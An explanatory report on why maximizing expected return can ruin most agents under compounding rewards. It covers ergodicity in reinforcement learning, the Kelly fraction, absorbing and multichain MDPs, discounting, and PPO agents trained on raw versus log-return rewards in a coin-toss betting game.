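# Optimizing time-average growth instead of expected return in reinforcement learning

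## How can a policy with a high expected return ruin almost every agent that follows it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers normally train it to maximize its expected return, which is the average total reward over a very large number of separate runs. A small group of researchers, including physicists and control engineers, has proposed maximizing the rate at which the program's gains grow along one very long run instead. In many problems, both targets lead to the same behaviour. The choice matters when gains and losses compound, so that each result multiplies what the program has already accumulated. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a high expected return can then shrink the accumulated gains of nearly every program that follows it towards zero.

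### The usual objective

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the *agent* and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Its policy determines when to search for cans, when to wait for someone to bring one, and when to go home and recharge.

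The *return* is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in one run. Chance plays a part in it, so the same policy can bring a high return in one run and a low one in the next. To rank policies, researchers need a single number for each, and the standard choice is the expected return

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ weights every possible run by its probability. Sutton and Barto regard this as more than a convenience. Their "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of some reward signal.

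However, a deployed agent gets only one run, while the expected return is an average over all the runs it might have had. This difference hardly matters if those runs have similar returns, but it matters a lot if a tiny fraction have returns so high that they raise the average far above the rest.

### A favourable bet that most agents lose

The standard example is a coin toss that Peters and Gell-Mann analysed as an economics problem in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014). Each round, heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails removes 40%. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent starts with 100 units, and its reward at each step is the change in its wealth, so its return at any moment is the wealth it holds.

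After one round the agent has either 150 or 60, so its expected wealth is 105. The mean factor per round is $\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$. Because the tosses are independent, the mean factors multiply, and expected wealth after $T$ rounds is $100\times1.05^T$, or about 13,150 after 100 rounds. An agent that maximizes expected return should therefore play every round.

After two rounds, the four equally likely sequences end at 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, as the formula predicts, but *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2026) points out that only one run in four ends above 100. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$. A run with equal numbers of heads and tails therefore loses 10% for every two rounds, a factor of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$ per round. Over 100 rounds, the median run has 50 heads and ends at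 $100\times0.9^{50}\approx0.52$.

An agent needs at least 56 heads in 100 rounds to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 13.6%. The table below, calculated here from the binomial distribution, groups all possible runs by number of heads and gives each group's share of the 13,150.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Final wealth | Share of runs | Share of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 or fewer | about 50 or less | 86.4% | 0.03% |
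| 56 to 64 | 126 to 192,000 | 13.4% | 6.4% |
| 65 to 70 | 480,000 to 47 million | 0.17% | 34.8% |
| 71 or more | 117 million or more | 0.0016% | 58.7% |

More than half of the mean final wealth comes from about one run in 62,000. Weighting each run by its final wealth is equivalent to replacing the fair coin with one that lands heads five times in seven, because heads multiplies wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6, a ratio of 5 to 2. The expected value therefore comes mostly from runs with about 71 heads in 100 flips, which a fair coin almost never produces.

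Simulations of the game support this. *Ergodicity economics a primer*, by the economics blogger Jason Collins, reports a simulation of 10,000 players who each started with 100 dollars and played 100 tosses. In it, 86% of the players lost money and the median player finished with 52 cents. The mean was 16,697 dollars, but a single player held 70% of all the wealth, with 117,183,281 dollars, the amount that 71 heads would pay. Collins later repeated the simulation for a conference talk, and *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (Collins, 2024) reports the same median but a mean of 22,303 dollars. Even 10,000 runs do not estimate the mean reliably, because it depends on whether the sample includes one or two extremely lucky players.

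In longer games, the simulated average falls even further short of the expected wealth. After 1,000 tosses the formula gives an expected wealth of about $1.5\times10^{23}$ dollars, while the average over the 10,000 players in the first simulation was 24 dollars. Most of the expected wealth now comes from runs with about 714 heads in 1,000 tosses, which are rarer than one in $10^{42}$, so no feasible simulation will contain one. The teaching notes *Random multiplicative processes*, which draw on a 1990 tutorial by the physicist Sidney Redner, describe the general pattern, in which the most probable outcomes dominate a simulated average until there are enough trials to include the rare ones.

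*Large deviations* (Young, 2009) gives the limiting case, in which each factor is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean of the product is always 1, but after $N$ rounds the product is 0 in all but one of the $2^N$ possible sequences, and $2^N$ in the remaining one.

In the coin toss, wealth never reaches exactly zero, because each tail takes only a share of what is left. But after about 175 rounds the median agent holds less than a hundredth of a unit, and would be bankrupt in any real currency because real currencies have a smallest coin.

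### Averaging over runs and averaging over time

There are two ways to average a fluctuating quantity. One is to fix a moment and average over more and more parallel runs. This gives the *ensemble average*, which for the return is the expected return. The other is to fix a single run and average over more and more steps.

*The infamous coin toss* explains why the expected return differs from what one player experiences over time by comparing a crowd with a single player. When a large crowd tosses once, about half get heads and half get tails, and their average wealth rises from 100 to 105. One player who tosses heads and then tails goes from 100 to 150 to 90. Both cases have equal numbers of heads and tails, but the crowd's results are added together, while the single player's results multiply because each toss changes the wealth left by the previous one.

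The law of large numbers makes this exact. It applies to sums, and wealth in this game is a product, so the first step is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Write $W_t$ for wealth after $t$ rounds. Each head adds $\ln1.5$ to log wealth and each tail adds $\ln0.6$. As the run gets longer, the share of heads converges to one half with probability one, and so

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\longrightarrow\;\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.6=\tfrac12\ln0.9\approx-0.053 .$$

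The limit of the quantity on the left is the *time-average growth rate*, which is the growth per step along one run as the run becomes infinitely long. Here it is negative, so the wealth of any agent that keeps playing with all of it will, with probability one, shrink towards zero at about 5% a round. The expected value still grows at 5% a round, because the two results take their limits in a different order. The expected value is the average over an ever larger number of agents after a fixed number of rounds, and enough of those agents get lucky to keep the average up. The time-average growth rate instead describes a fixed number of agents as the game gets longer, and eventually every agent's losses outweigh its gains.

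A process is *ergodic* when the two averages are equal. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Ludwig Boltzmann introduced the idea in physics in the 1870s. For reinforcement learning, Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the average reward over infinitely many runs, at any given step, equals the average reward along one infinitely long run with probability one. The rewards in the coin toss are not ergodic. Across runs, the average reward is 5 units at the first step and about 626 at the hundredth, and it keeps growing, while along a single run the average reward tends to zero. The changes in log wealth are ergodic, averaging about $-0.053$ both across runs and along a single run.

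Compounding makes the average over many players differ from the average for one player over time. Under *multiplicative dynamics*, each step multiplies what the agent already has. Peters and Gell-Mann contrast this with additive dynamics, where each step adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on current wealth. If heads always pays 50 units and tails always costs 40, the average gain is 5 units a round, both over many players and for one player over time. In the 2024 simulation of this additive game, Collins found a mean of 602 dollars after 100 tosses and a median of 600, and 87% of players came out ahead. (More than half of the players fell below zero at some point, so this result depends on players being allowed to continue in debt.) Maximizing expected gain is good advice for a single long run of the additive game but bad advice for the multiplicative one, even though the first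 toss is identical in both.

The coin toss is one case of a general result, which *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* includes in its review of multiplicative random walks. Whenever the factors vary, the mean of the product grows faster than its median. If the fluctuations are not too large, the time-average growth rate is roughly the mean percentage gain minus half the variance. For the coin toss that gives $0.05-\tfrac12(0.45)^2\approx-0.051$, close to the exact value of $-0.053$. The growth rate is negative because half the variance is about twice the mean gain.

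The ensemble average describes the growth of a very large group of players who pool their wealth after every round and share it equally. Each of them would grow richer by close to 5% a round. Peters and Gell-Mann grant that expected values can matter to a member of such a group, but they object to applying them to a lone decision-maker, who cannot pool wealth across possible outcomes.

### How much to bet

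So far the agent has had to bet all of its wealth or none. Baumann and colleagues let it choose a fraction $F$ of its wealth, between 0 and 1, to bet on the coin toss. Heads then multiplies total wealth by $1+0.5F$, and tails multiplies it by $1-0.4F$.

Expected wealth after $T$ rounds is now $100\,(1+0.05F)^T$. This rises with $F$ all the way, so an agent that maximizes expected return should set $F=1$. The time-average growth rate is

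$$g(F)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F)=\tfrac12\ln\left(1+0.1F-0.2F^2\right).$$

The logarithm is largest where the expression in its brackets is largest. Setting the derivative of that expression, $0.1-0.4F$, to zero gives $F=0.25$. At that fraction the bracket equals 1.0125, and wealth grows each round by a factor of $\sqrt{1.0125}$, or about 0.62%. The bracket falls back to 1 at $F=0.5$. An agent that stakes more than half its wealth will lose money in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected return. The table below, also calculated here, gives the results for five fractions.

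| Fraction staked | Mean factor per round | Long-run factor per round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.0125 | 1.0062 | 346 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 1.025 | 1 | 1,181 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.0375 | 0.981 | 3,970 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.949 | 13,150 | 0.52 |

An optimum exists because the mean gain rises in proportion to $F$, while the variance, and with it the amount by which volatility reduces growth, rises with $F^2$. The gain therefore exceeds this reduction for small stakes but not for large ones. The two averages still differ at $F=0.25$, but most individual runs now do well. In a simulation by Collins, 70% of the players were ahead after 100 rounds and 95% after 1,000, when the median was almost 50,000 dollars. (Some accounts give the best stake in this game as 10%, but they mean the same bet, because they count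 only the money that the player can lose, which is 40% of the 25%.) Baumann and colleagues also trained an agent on the game, and when its reward was plain wealth, it too learned to bet so much that most of its runs ended in losses.

The share of wealth that maximizes the time-average growth rate is called the *Kelly fraction*, after Kelly (1956). Betting this fraction is *growth-optimal* here, meaning that no other policy has a higher growth rate. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly's paper on communication theory, derives the fraction using the example of a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers do. If the wire is perfect, the gambler should bet everything and double the money each time. If the wire is right only with probability $q$, betting everything still maximizes expected capital, which grows as $(2q)^N$ over $N$ even-money bets,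 but the gambler loses everything at the first wrong message. The growth rate is highest at a fraction $2q-1$, which is 20% of the bankroll for a wire that is right 60% of the time. Over an unending series of bets, a gambler who stakes this fraction will, with probability one, get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction and stay ahead.

Kelly noted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke, so it cannot be chosen from the growth rate alone. Kelly also imagined a gambler whose wife allows one dollar a week for betting and no reinvestment of winnings. This gambler should maximize expected winnings, because nothing compounds. Kelly justified the logarithm on the grounds that it "is additive in repeated bets", which lets the law of large numbers apply, and explicitly denied that it had anything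 to do with the value the gambler attaches to money.

Peters and co-authors adopted this mathematics and justified it by appealing to ergodicity. They argue that one should first check whether a quantity's expected value also describes its behaviour over time and, if it doesn't, find a transformation of the quantity for which it does. For the coin toss, that transformation is the logarithm, which gives Kelly's rule. Economists dispute whether this justification adds anything. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) calls it a "new metaphysical justification" for traditional growth optimization.

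## In which reinforcement learning problems do the two averages differ?

In many problems, the average over runs equals the average along one long run, though not in the coin toss. When the two agree, an agent that maximizes expected return also does well over a single long run. Whether they agree depends on how the environment moves between states and on what determines each reward.

Researchers usually describe both with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Under a fixed policy, the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, which moves between states with set probabilities.

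The word "ergodic" has two meanings here. In an ergodic MDP, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy, so its starting state stops mattering in the long run. A reward process is ergodic if its two averages agree, which can happen even if the MDP is not ergodic. In a 2023 example from Baumann and colleagues, the agent stays in its starting state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The MDP is not ergodic because the agent never visits the other states, but both averages are 1.

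### When the averages must agree

Two theorems in the 2026 paper by Baumann and colleagues largely rule out non-ergodic rewards in simple ergodic MDPs. Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a reward that depends only on the action and on the move from one state to the next.

The first theorem covers chains that can reach any state from any other and do not revisit their states in a fixed rhythm, such as only on every second step. Such a chain has a *stationary distribution*, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state. If the starting state is drawn at random from this distribution, then with probability one the average reward along a single endless run equals the expected reward at every step.

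The second theorem allows any starting state. It also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good, as long as every run ends up in the same *recurrent class*, a set of states that the agent never leaves and keeps revisiting. The expected reward may then differ from the long-run average at first, but it approaches that average as the run goes on.

Both proofs show that the two averages equal the same number,

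$$\rho=\sum_{s,s'} d(s)\,P(s,s')\,g(s,s'),$$

where $d(s)$ is the long-run share of time in state $s$, $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and $g(s,s')$ is the reward for that move. Along one run, the move from $s$ to $s'$ makes up a share $d(s)P(s,s')$ of all steps in the long run. Across many runs, the same product is the share of agents making that move at any one late step.

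Suppose a machine earns 6 points in each step it works and nothing while it is broken. It breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a broken machine starts working again with probability 0.5. In the long run it works five sixths of the time and earns an average of 5 points per step. For machines that start in working order, the expected reward is 6 at the first step, then 5.4, 5.16 and 5.06, and the difference from 5 shrinks by 60% at each step.

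The condition that rules out periodic behavior is mostly technical. An agent that alternates between a state worth 2 points and a state worth 0 has an expected reward of either 2 or 0 at any given step. But every run averages 1 point per step, so maximizing expected return does no harm.

The theorems cover one policy at a time, but a learning agent tries many. The classical solution is to assume that every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent class. Baumann and colleagues consider this too restrictive and require only that there is one best policy, that it leads to a single recurrent class, and that the agent can escape from any other region it enters while learning.

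### A random walk that is ergodic after all

Baumann and colleagues (2023) give an example of an ergodic MDP whose rewards are supposedly non-ergodic. An agent moves between two states, with a 50% chance of switching at each step. It receives +1 in one state and −1 in the other, so its return is a random walk. The expected reward is 0, but the variance of the return grows without limit, and Baumann and colleagues conclude that the two averages differ.

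This conclusion is wrong by the paper's own definition, which uses the return divided by the number of steps. After $T$ steps, the return is typically about $\sqrt{T}$ in size, so the average reward is typically about $1/\sqrt{T}$ in size. After 10,000 steps, for example, the return is typically about 100 away from zero, but the average reward is only about 0.01 away. By the strong law of large numbers, the average reward tends with probability one to its expected value, 0. The first theorem of the 2026 paper covers this example if the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

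The return, unlike the reward, is non-ergodic. Peters and Werner (2017), in *A recipe for irreproducible results*, analysed Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. At any fixed time, the average position over many runs tends to 0. The average position along one run up to time $t$ has a variance of $t/3$, so it never converges. Because it changes more and more slowly, it can appear to have settled, but another run will appear to settle at a different value. By the same formula, the average position over 10,000 steps of the walk with rewards of +1 and −1 is typically about 58 points from zero. This does not affect the usual objective, because the average reward per step still converges.

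So the two averages of the reward can differ only if a problem violates one of the theorems' assumptions. The 2026 paper describes several ways this can happen: rewards can compound, the agent can get stuck in an absorbing state, or the environment can have disconnected regions or change over time. Expected return is more misleading in some of these cases than in others.

### Compounding rewards

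In the coin toss, each reward is a share of the agent's accumulated wealth, so it depends on earlier rewards, which an MDP does not allow. Adding current wealth to the state fixes this, because the reward then depends only on the current state, the stake and the toss. However, the new MDP has infinitely many states, and wealth never settles into a stationary distribution.

This is easiest to see when the agent stakes half its wealth each round. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1.25 and tails by 0.8, so one head and one tail cancel exactly. After any number of rounds, wealth is $100\times1.25^{k}$, where $k$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The exponent $k$ is the same random walk as before, and its range keeps widening. After 100 rounds, about 70% of runs hold between 11 and 931 units. After 10,000 rounds, the same share hold between about $2\times10^{-8}$ and 490 billion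 units. With most other stakes, wealth also drifts up or down while its range widens.

The rewards in this game are changes in wealth, so they become as spread out as wealth itself. In the ordinary random walk, each reward is +1 or −1 whatever the return so far. A state without a stationary distribution is therefore not enough to make the two averages differ. Baumann and colleagues contrast a controller that keeps the water in a tank near a target level with a robot that has to cover as much distance as possible. The water level settles into a stationary distribution, but the distance does not. Even so, the two averages of the robot's reward agree if the reward is the distance covered in each step and the robot's speed does not depend on how far it has already come.

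In *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, Peters and Klein (2012) studied the continuous version of compounding, a common model of stock prices and populations. In this model, volatility lowers the long-run growth rate by exactly half the variance. In their simulations, the expected value grew at 5%, while a single run shrank at 5% over a long time. They also proved that the average over any finite number of runs eventually falls back to the lower rate. Averaging over more runs only delays this. According to a curve they fitted to the simulations, each doubling of the number of runs added about 2.7 units of time before the average strayed from the expected value by a set amount.

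Compounding can make the expected value infinite even in a process that is certain to end. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a state that triples the agent's total on every visit, after which the agent stays or leaves for good with equal probability. Half the runs multiply the total by 3, and 15 in 16 multiply it by 81 or less. But the expected factor is $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac14\cdot9+\tfrac18\cdot27+\dots$, which is infinite. If each visit added 3 points instead, the expected gain would be 6 points.

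### Absorbing states and the delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on an average of one trip in a hundred. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points compared with 80, but a robot that always takes it will, with probability one, eventually be destroyed. Destruction is an absorbing state, which means that the agent can never leave it.

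This looks like the coin toss, but the expected return is not at fault here. The figure of 89 points is the expected reward for a single trip by a robot that is still intact. The expected return counts all trips, including those that a destroyed robot never makes. If a destroyed robot earns nothing for its last trip, the expected total over $n$ trips on the direct route is

$$90\left(0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^n\right)=8910\left(1-0.99^n\right),$$

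which can never exceed 8,910 points. The safe route's total of $80n$ has no such limit. The table below, calculated here, compares the two.

| Planned trips | Chance of surviving the direct route | Expected total, direct | Total, safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

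If both robots make the same number of trips, the safe route pulls ahead at the 23rd trip, although each safe trip takes twice as long. If they have the same amount of time instead, the safe route pulls ahead after about 1,900 steps. By then, a robot on the direct route would have had a 15% chance of surviving its 190 planned trips. An agent that maximizes expected return over any period longer than that will choose the safe route. The mistake in the example is to look only one trip ahead, and the paper's own comment on the example warns against "short-term averages".

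The direct route even satisfies the conditions of the second theorem, since every run ends in the same recurrent class, the single state "destroyed". The expected reward per trip falls from 89.1 to 88.2 and eventually to 0. The average reward along a single run also tends to 0, so the two averages agree in the long run, although they differ early on.

The Russian roulette example in the 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues has the same problem. If many people play one round each, one in six dies, while one person who keeps playing will eventually die with probability one. But this compares one round with many. If the whole group played 13 rounds, fewer than 10% would survive, and the group average would show the danger just as clearly.

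An absorbing state does make the expected return misleading if rewards also compound fast enough. Suppose that each delivery by the direct route raised the robot's earnings from the next one by 2%, while the safe route always paid 80 points. The expected reward per trip on the direct route would then start at 89 points and grow each time by a factor of $1.02\times0.99\approx1.01$, because the growth in earnings more than makes up for the falling chance of survival. The direct route would have the higher expected return over any period, although every robot that kept taking it would eventually be destroyed. Similarly, Kelly's gambler maximises expected wealth by betting everything on tips from an unreliable wire, but eventually loses it all.

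### Disconnected regions

Some environments have several regions with no way back from one to another. An MDP is *multichain* if a policy can lead to more than one recurrent class. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) treats multichain MDPs as the most general class, which contains all the better-behaved ones. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, argue that real systems are often multichain because some actions are irreversible. A robot may drive down a slope too steep to climb back up, or damage its parts on a risky route. In a *communicating* MDP, by contrast, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

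Physicists call this kind of non-ergodicity strong ergodicity breaking. Peters and Werner describe it as a system's possible states being divided into basins that cannot reach one another, so a long-run average depends on the basin in which the system starts. If half of all robots start in a region worth 90 points per trip and half in a region worth 80, the average over robots is 85, but no single robot's long-run average approaches 85.

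Baumann and colleagues return to the delivery robot, which might now start work in either a small town or a big city with different risks. They warn that the policy with the best average over both places may be wrong for each of them. Suppose one policy earns 100 points in the town and nothing in the city, a second earns the reverse, and a third earns 60 in both. If the two places are equally likely, the third policy has the highest expected return, although another policy earns more in each place. This problem arises only if the robot cannot tell where it is. If its policy can depend on the location, the policy with the highest expected return is also the best one in each place. Over a long run, even a robot that doesn't know its location at the start can find out by trying the options, losing little reward in the process.

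The harder case is when a single random event decides which region the agent ends up in. Suppose one action leads, with equal probability, to a region that gives 10 points per step forever or to one that gives nothing, while another action leads to a region that gives 4 points per step. The first action has the higher expected reward, at 5 points per step, but half of the agents that take it get nothing. The time average over one endless run does not settle the choice, because for the first action that average is random, either 10 or 0 however long the run lasts. To rank the actions, one must decide how to weigh the possible outcomes against each other, which taking a time average was meant to avoid.

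### Changing environments

The theorems also assume that transition probabilities stay the same, but these change in *continual reinforcement learning*, where an agent has to keep adapting. An environment can also seem to change when its rules are fixed. Baumann and colleagues mention agents that are too limited to model a complex world, and groups of agents that learn at the same time. For instance, if several delivery robots are learning their routes, the street one robot uses most may become congested although that robot's policy has not changed.

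The effect on the two averages depends on whether the change is the same in every run. If a street gives 10 points per step for the first 1,000 steps and 2 points after that, the expected reward is 10 early on, while the average along an endless run is 2. The expected return over the robot's working life still counts each reward at the step when the robot receives it, so it remains a sensible target. If the change is random and permanent, so that the street keeps giving high rewards in some runs but not in others, the robot faces the same difficulty as with disconnected regions. In either case, a policy trained on old conditions may perform badly later, even if the agent maximizes growth.

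### Why average-reward learning does not solve the coin toss

There is already a branch of reinforcement learning that optimizes long-run performance. *Average-reward reinforcement learning* ranks policies by their *gain*, which Yu and Heidt define for a starting state $s$ as

$$g_\pi(s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_s^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right].$$

This takes the expectation before letting the number of steps grow, so it can differ from an average over time, even though it looks like one. The order makes no difference where the second theorem applies, because every run has the same average, but it matters a lot when rewards compound.

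In the coin toss, an agent that stakes a fraction $F$ of its wealth has an expected average reward over $N$ rounds of

$$\frac{100\left[(1+0.05F)^N-1\right]}{N}.$$

Over 100 rounds, this is about 130 units per round for $F=1$ and about 2.5 for the Kelly fraction of $F=0.25$. For any number of rounds, $F=1$ gives the highest value, which is why Baumann and colleagues conclude that average-reward learning would still bet everything. (Strictly speaking, the gain is infinite for every $F$ above 0, so the limit itself cannot rank the stakes.)

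Finding the best stake requires measuring how fast wealth grows. Averaging the change in wealth along a single run, without taking an expectation, would only rule out the ruinous stakes. This average tends to 0 if $F$ is above 0.5, because wealth shrinks towards zero. It tends to infinity for every $F$ between 0 and 0.5, because wealth grows exponentially, so it cannot be used to rank stakes that all make money, such as 0.1 and 0.25.

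Baier and colleagues use a plant population to show how the order of the two operations matters. The population grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad year, and the two are equally likely. The mean yearly factor is $\tfrac12(1.3)+\tfrac12(0.75)=1.025$, so the expected population grows by 2.5% a year. But one good year and one bad year multiply the population by $1.3\times0.75=0.975$, so a typical population shrinks by about 1.3% a year. After 100 years, the expected population is about 11.8 times the original size, and the median is 28% of it. After 1,000 years, the expected population is about 53 billion times the original size, and the median is about three millionths of it.

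The expected population grows to infinity over time, but the population itself goes to 0 with probability one, so the expectation of its limit is 0. Baier and colleagues define their objective as the expectation of the limit, so they conclude that the plant will die out. They also prove that in chains where every state can reach every other, the expected value of the infinite product is 0 if the long-run average of the logarithm of the factors is negative, and infinite if that average is positive. Their objective therefore depends on whether the time-average growth rate is above or below zero, but it treats all positive growth rates as equally good.

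### Discounting

Most reinforcement learning algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite in many problems, but betting everything is still the choice that maximizes the expected total in the coin toss, because a higher stake raises the expected reward in every round. This is true for any discount factor that keeps the expected total finite.

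For the delivery robot, discounting can cause the mistake. If each trip's points count on arrival, the direct route has a discounted total of about 770 points at $\gamma=0.99$ and the safe route has 359, according to a calculation made for this report. The safe route has the higher total only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.9992. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on expected return as a 1% chance at every step that the run ends. That chance adds up to almost 10% over a ten-step trip, so the 1% risk from the crowd hardly matters by comparison.

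*Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2019) derives a discount factor from the aim of maximizing growth. A person chooses between a smaller payment and a larger, later one, both certain, and always picks the one that makes their wealth grow faster. The discount factor depends on whether wealth compounds and on whether taking the earlier payment lets the person make the next decision sooner. This is the case for a freelancer who can start a new project as soon as the last one is finished, but not for a day labourer who chooses one job every evening. In the table below, $H$ is the time until the earlier payment, $D$ is the further delay until the later one, and $r$ is the rate at which existing wealth grows. Each formula gives the factor by which the person discounts the later payment.

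| | Next decision comes at a fixed time | Next decision comes after the chosen payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive dynamics | no discounting | $1/(1+D/H)$ |
| Multiplicative dynamics | $e^{-rD}$ | about $e^{-rD}/(1+D/H)$ for small payments |

The usual discounting in reinforcement learning matches the lower left entry, with $\gamma=e^{-r}$ per step, so it would suit an agent that decides at fixed times and can reinvest its rewards at a steady rate. If such an agent cannot reinvest its rewards, it should not discount them.

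In the lower right case, the best choice also depends on wealth. Adamou and colleagues compare receiving 1,000 dollars after one year with receiving 2,500 dollars after two, when existing wealth grows by 3% a year. The earlier payment gives faster growth for someone with 500 dollars (about 1.1 per year against 0.9), but the later payment gives faster growth for someone with 5,500 dollars (0.21 against 0.19). A single discount factor therefore could not produce both choices.

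These results do not yet extend to reinforcement learning, where rewards are uncertain. Adamou and colleagues left uncertain payments for later work. In 2023, Baumann and colleagues suggested that maximizing growth might eventually make the discount factor unnecessary, but their 2026 paper still lists the connection between maximizing growth and discounting as an open question.

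## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for logarithmic growth?

In the coin toss, an algorithm that maximizes expected return bets everything if its reward is the change in wealth, but it can find the Kelly fraction if its reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth. This *log-return reward* needs no new learning method, and researchers who build trading programs used it years before Baumann and colleagues used ergodicity to justify it.

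### How growth becomes a sum

If $W_t$ is the agent's wealth after step $t$, the log-return reward is

$$r_t=\ln W_t-\ln W_{t-1}=\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} .$$

When these rewards are added up over a run, each intermediate value of $\ln W_t$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the first and last values:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}.$$

For example, a player whose wealth goes from 100 to 150 to 90 receives rewards of 0.405 and −0.511. They add up to −0.105, which is the logarithm of 90/100. Dividing the sum by the number of steps gives the run's growth rate per step, so an algorithm that maximizes the expected sum of rewards now maximizes expected logarithmic growth.

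In the coin toss, a stake of $F$ has the same expected log-return reward $g(F)$ in every round, however rich the agent is. The expected sum over $T$ rounds is therefore $T\,g(F)$ for a constant stake, which is highest at $F=0.25$ for any $T$. Discounting doesn't change the best stake either, because the stake in one round doesn't affect the log-return rewards in later rounds.

The logarithm also keeps the rewards from growing with the agent's wealth. An agent that stakes all of its 47 million units will gain about 23 million or lose about 19 million on the next toss, but its log-return reward is still either 0.405 or −0.511.

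### When the logarithm fits

The log-return reward measures growth correctly only if wealth compounds. In the additive game, where heads pays 50 units and tails costs 40, an agent with wealth $W$ that looks one round ahead accepts the bet only if $(W+50)(W-40)>W^2$, that is, if $W>200$. A poorer agent refuses a bet that earns an average of 5 units a round, both across runs and within a single run. The agent has no reason to be so cautious in this game, because it can go into debt.

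The designer also has to know which quantity compounds and measure it at every step. This is easy for a portfolio or a bankroll but much harder for a robot whose score depends on its past in some unknown way, so Baumann and colleagues also tried learning a transformation from data.

Finally, wealth must stay above zero. Many reinforcement learning tasks violate this condition because their returns start at zero or can become negative. Even in a betting game, an agent that loses everything receives a reward of minus infinity. This is correct for an endless game, since no later gain can make up for a total loss, but an algorithm cannot compute a useful average from it.

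### Training an agent on the coin toss

Baumann and colleagues tested both rewards on the version of the game in which the agent chooses its stake each round. They used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that starts with a partly random policy. After each batch of experience, PPO compares the rewards that followed each action with the rewards the agent predicted, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. It also limits how much each update can change the policy, so that one lucky batch doesn't undo earlier learning.

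They trained one agent on changes in wealth and another on changes in log wealth, using the default settings of an existing PPO implementation. The agent rewarded for changes in wealth trained for 100,000 episodes. They then ran each policy 100 times, starting each run with 100 units and playing 1,000 rounds. The table below lists their results, followed by theoretical values for three constant stakes, calculated for this report.

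| Policy | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with raw reward, 100 runs | 0.00025 | 115 |
| PPO with log-return reward, 100 runs | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Constant stake of 0.10 | 5,370 | 14,660 |
| Constant stake of 0.25 | 49,800 | 24.8 million |
| Constant stake of 1 | about $10^{-21}$ | about $10^{23}$ |

The agent with the log-return reward did far better by both measures, including the mean, which the other agent was supposed to maximize. This happened because 100 runs are too few to include the rare, enormous returns that make up most of the expected value. When Baumann and colleagues ran the raw-reward policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, three times the mean of the log-return agent. They think such rare returns also shaped the policy during training, because a few of the 100,000 episodes brought enormous returns and PPO therefore learned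 to value large stakes highly.

Still, the raw-reward agent did not learn to bet everything, which would have left a median of about $10^{-21}$. A constant stake of 0.69 would explain its median of 0.00025, but the mean over a million runs would then typically exceed ten billion, and the actual mean was 48,010. So its stake must have varied, and it may have bet less once it was rich. PPO found a policy that ruins most runs but is far from the one that maximizes expected wealth.

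The log-return agent also missed its optimum, with a median about a ninth of what the Kelly fraction gives. Both its median and its mean fit a constant stake of about 0.10, so it seems to have bet less than half the best amount.

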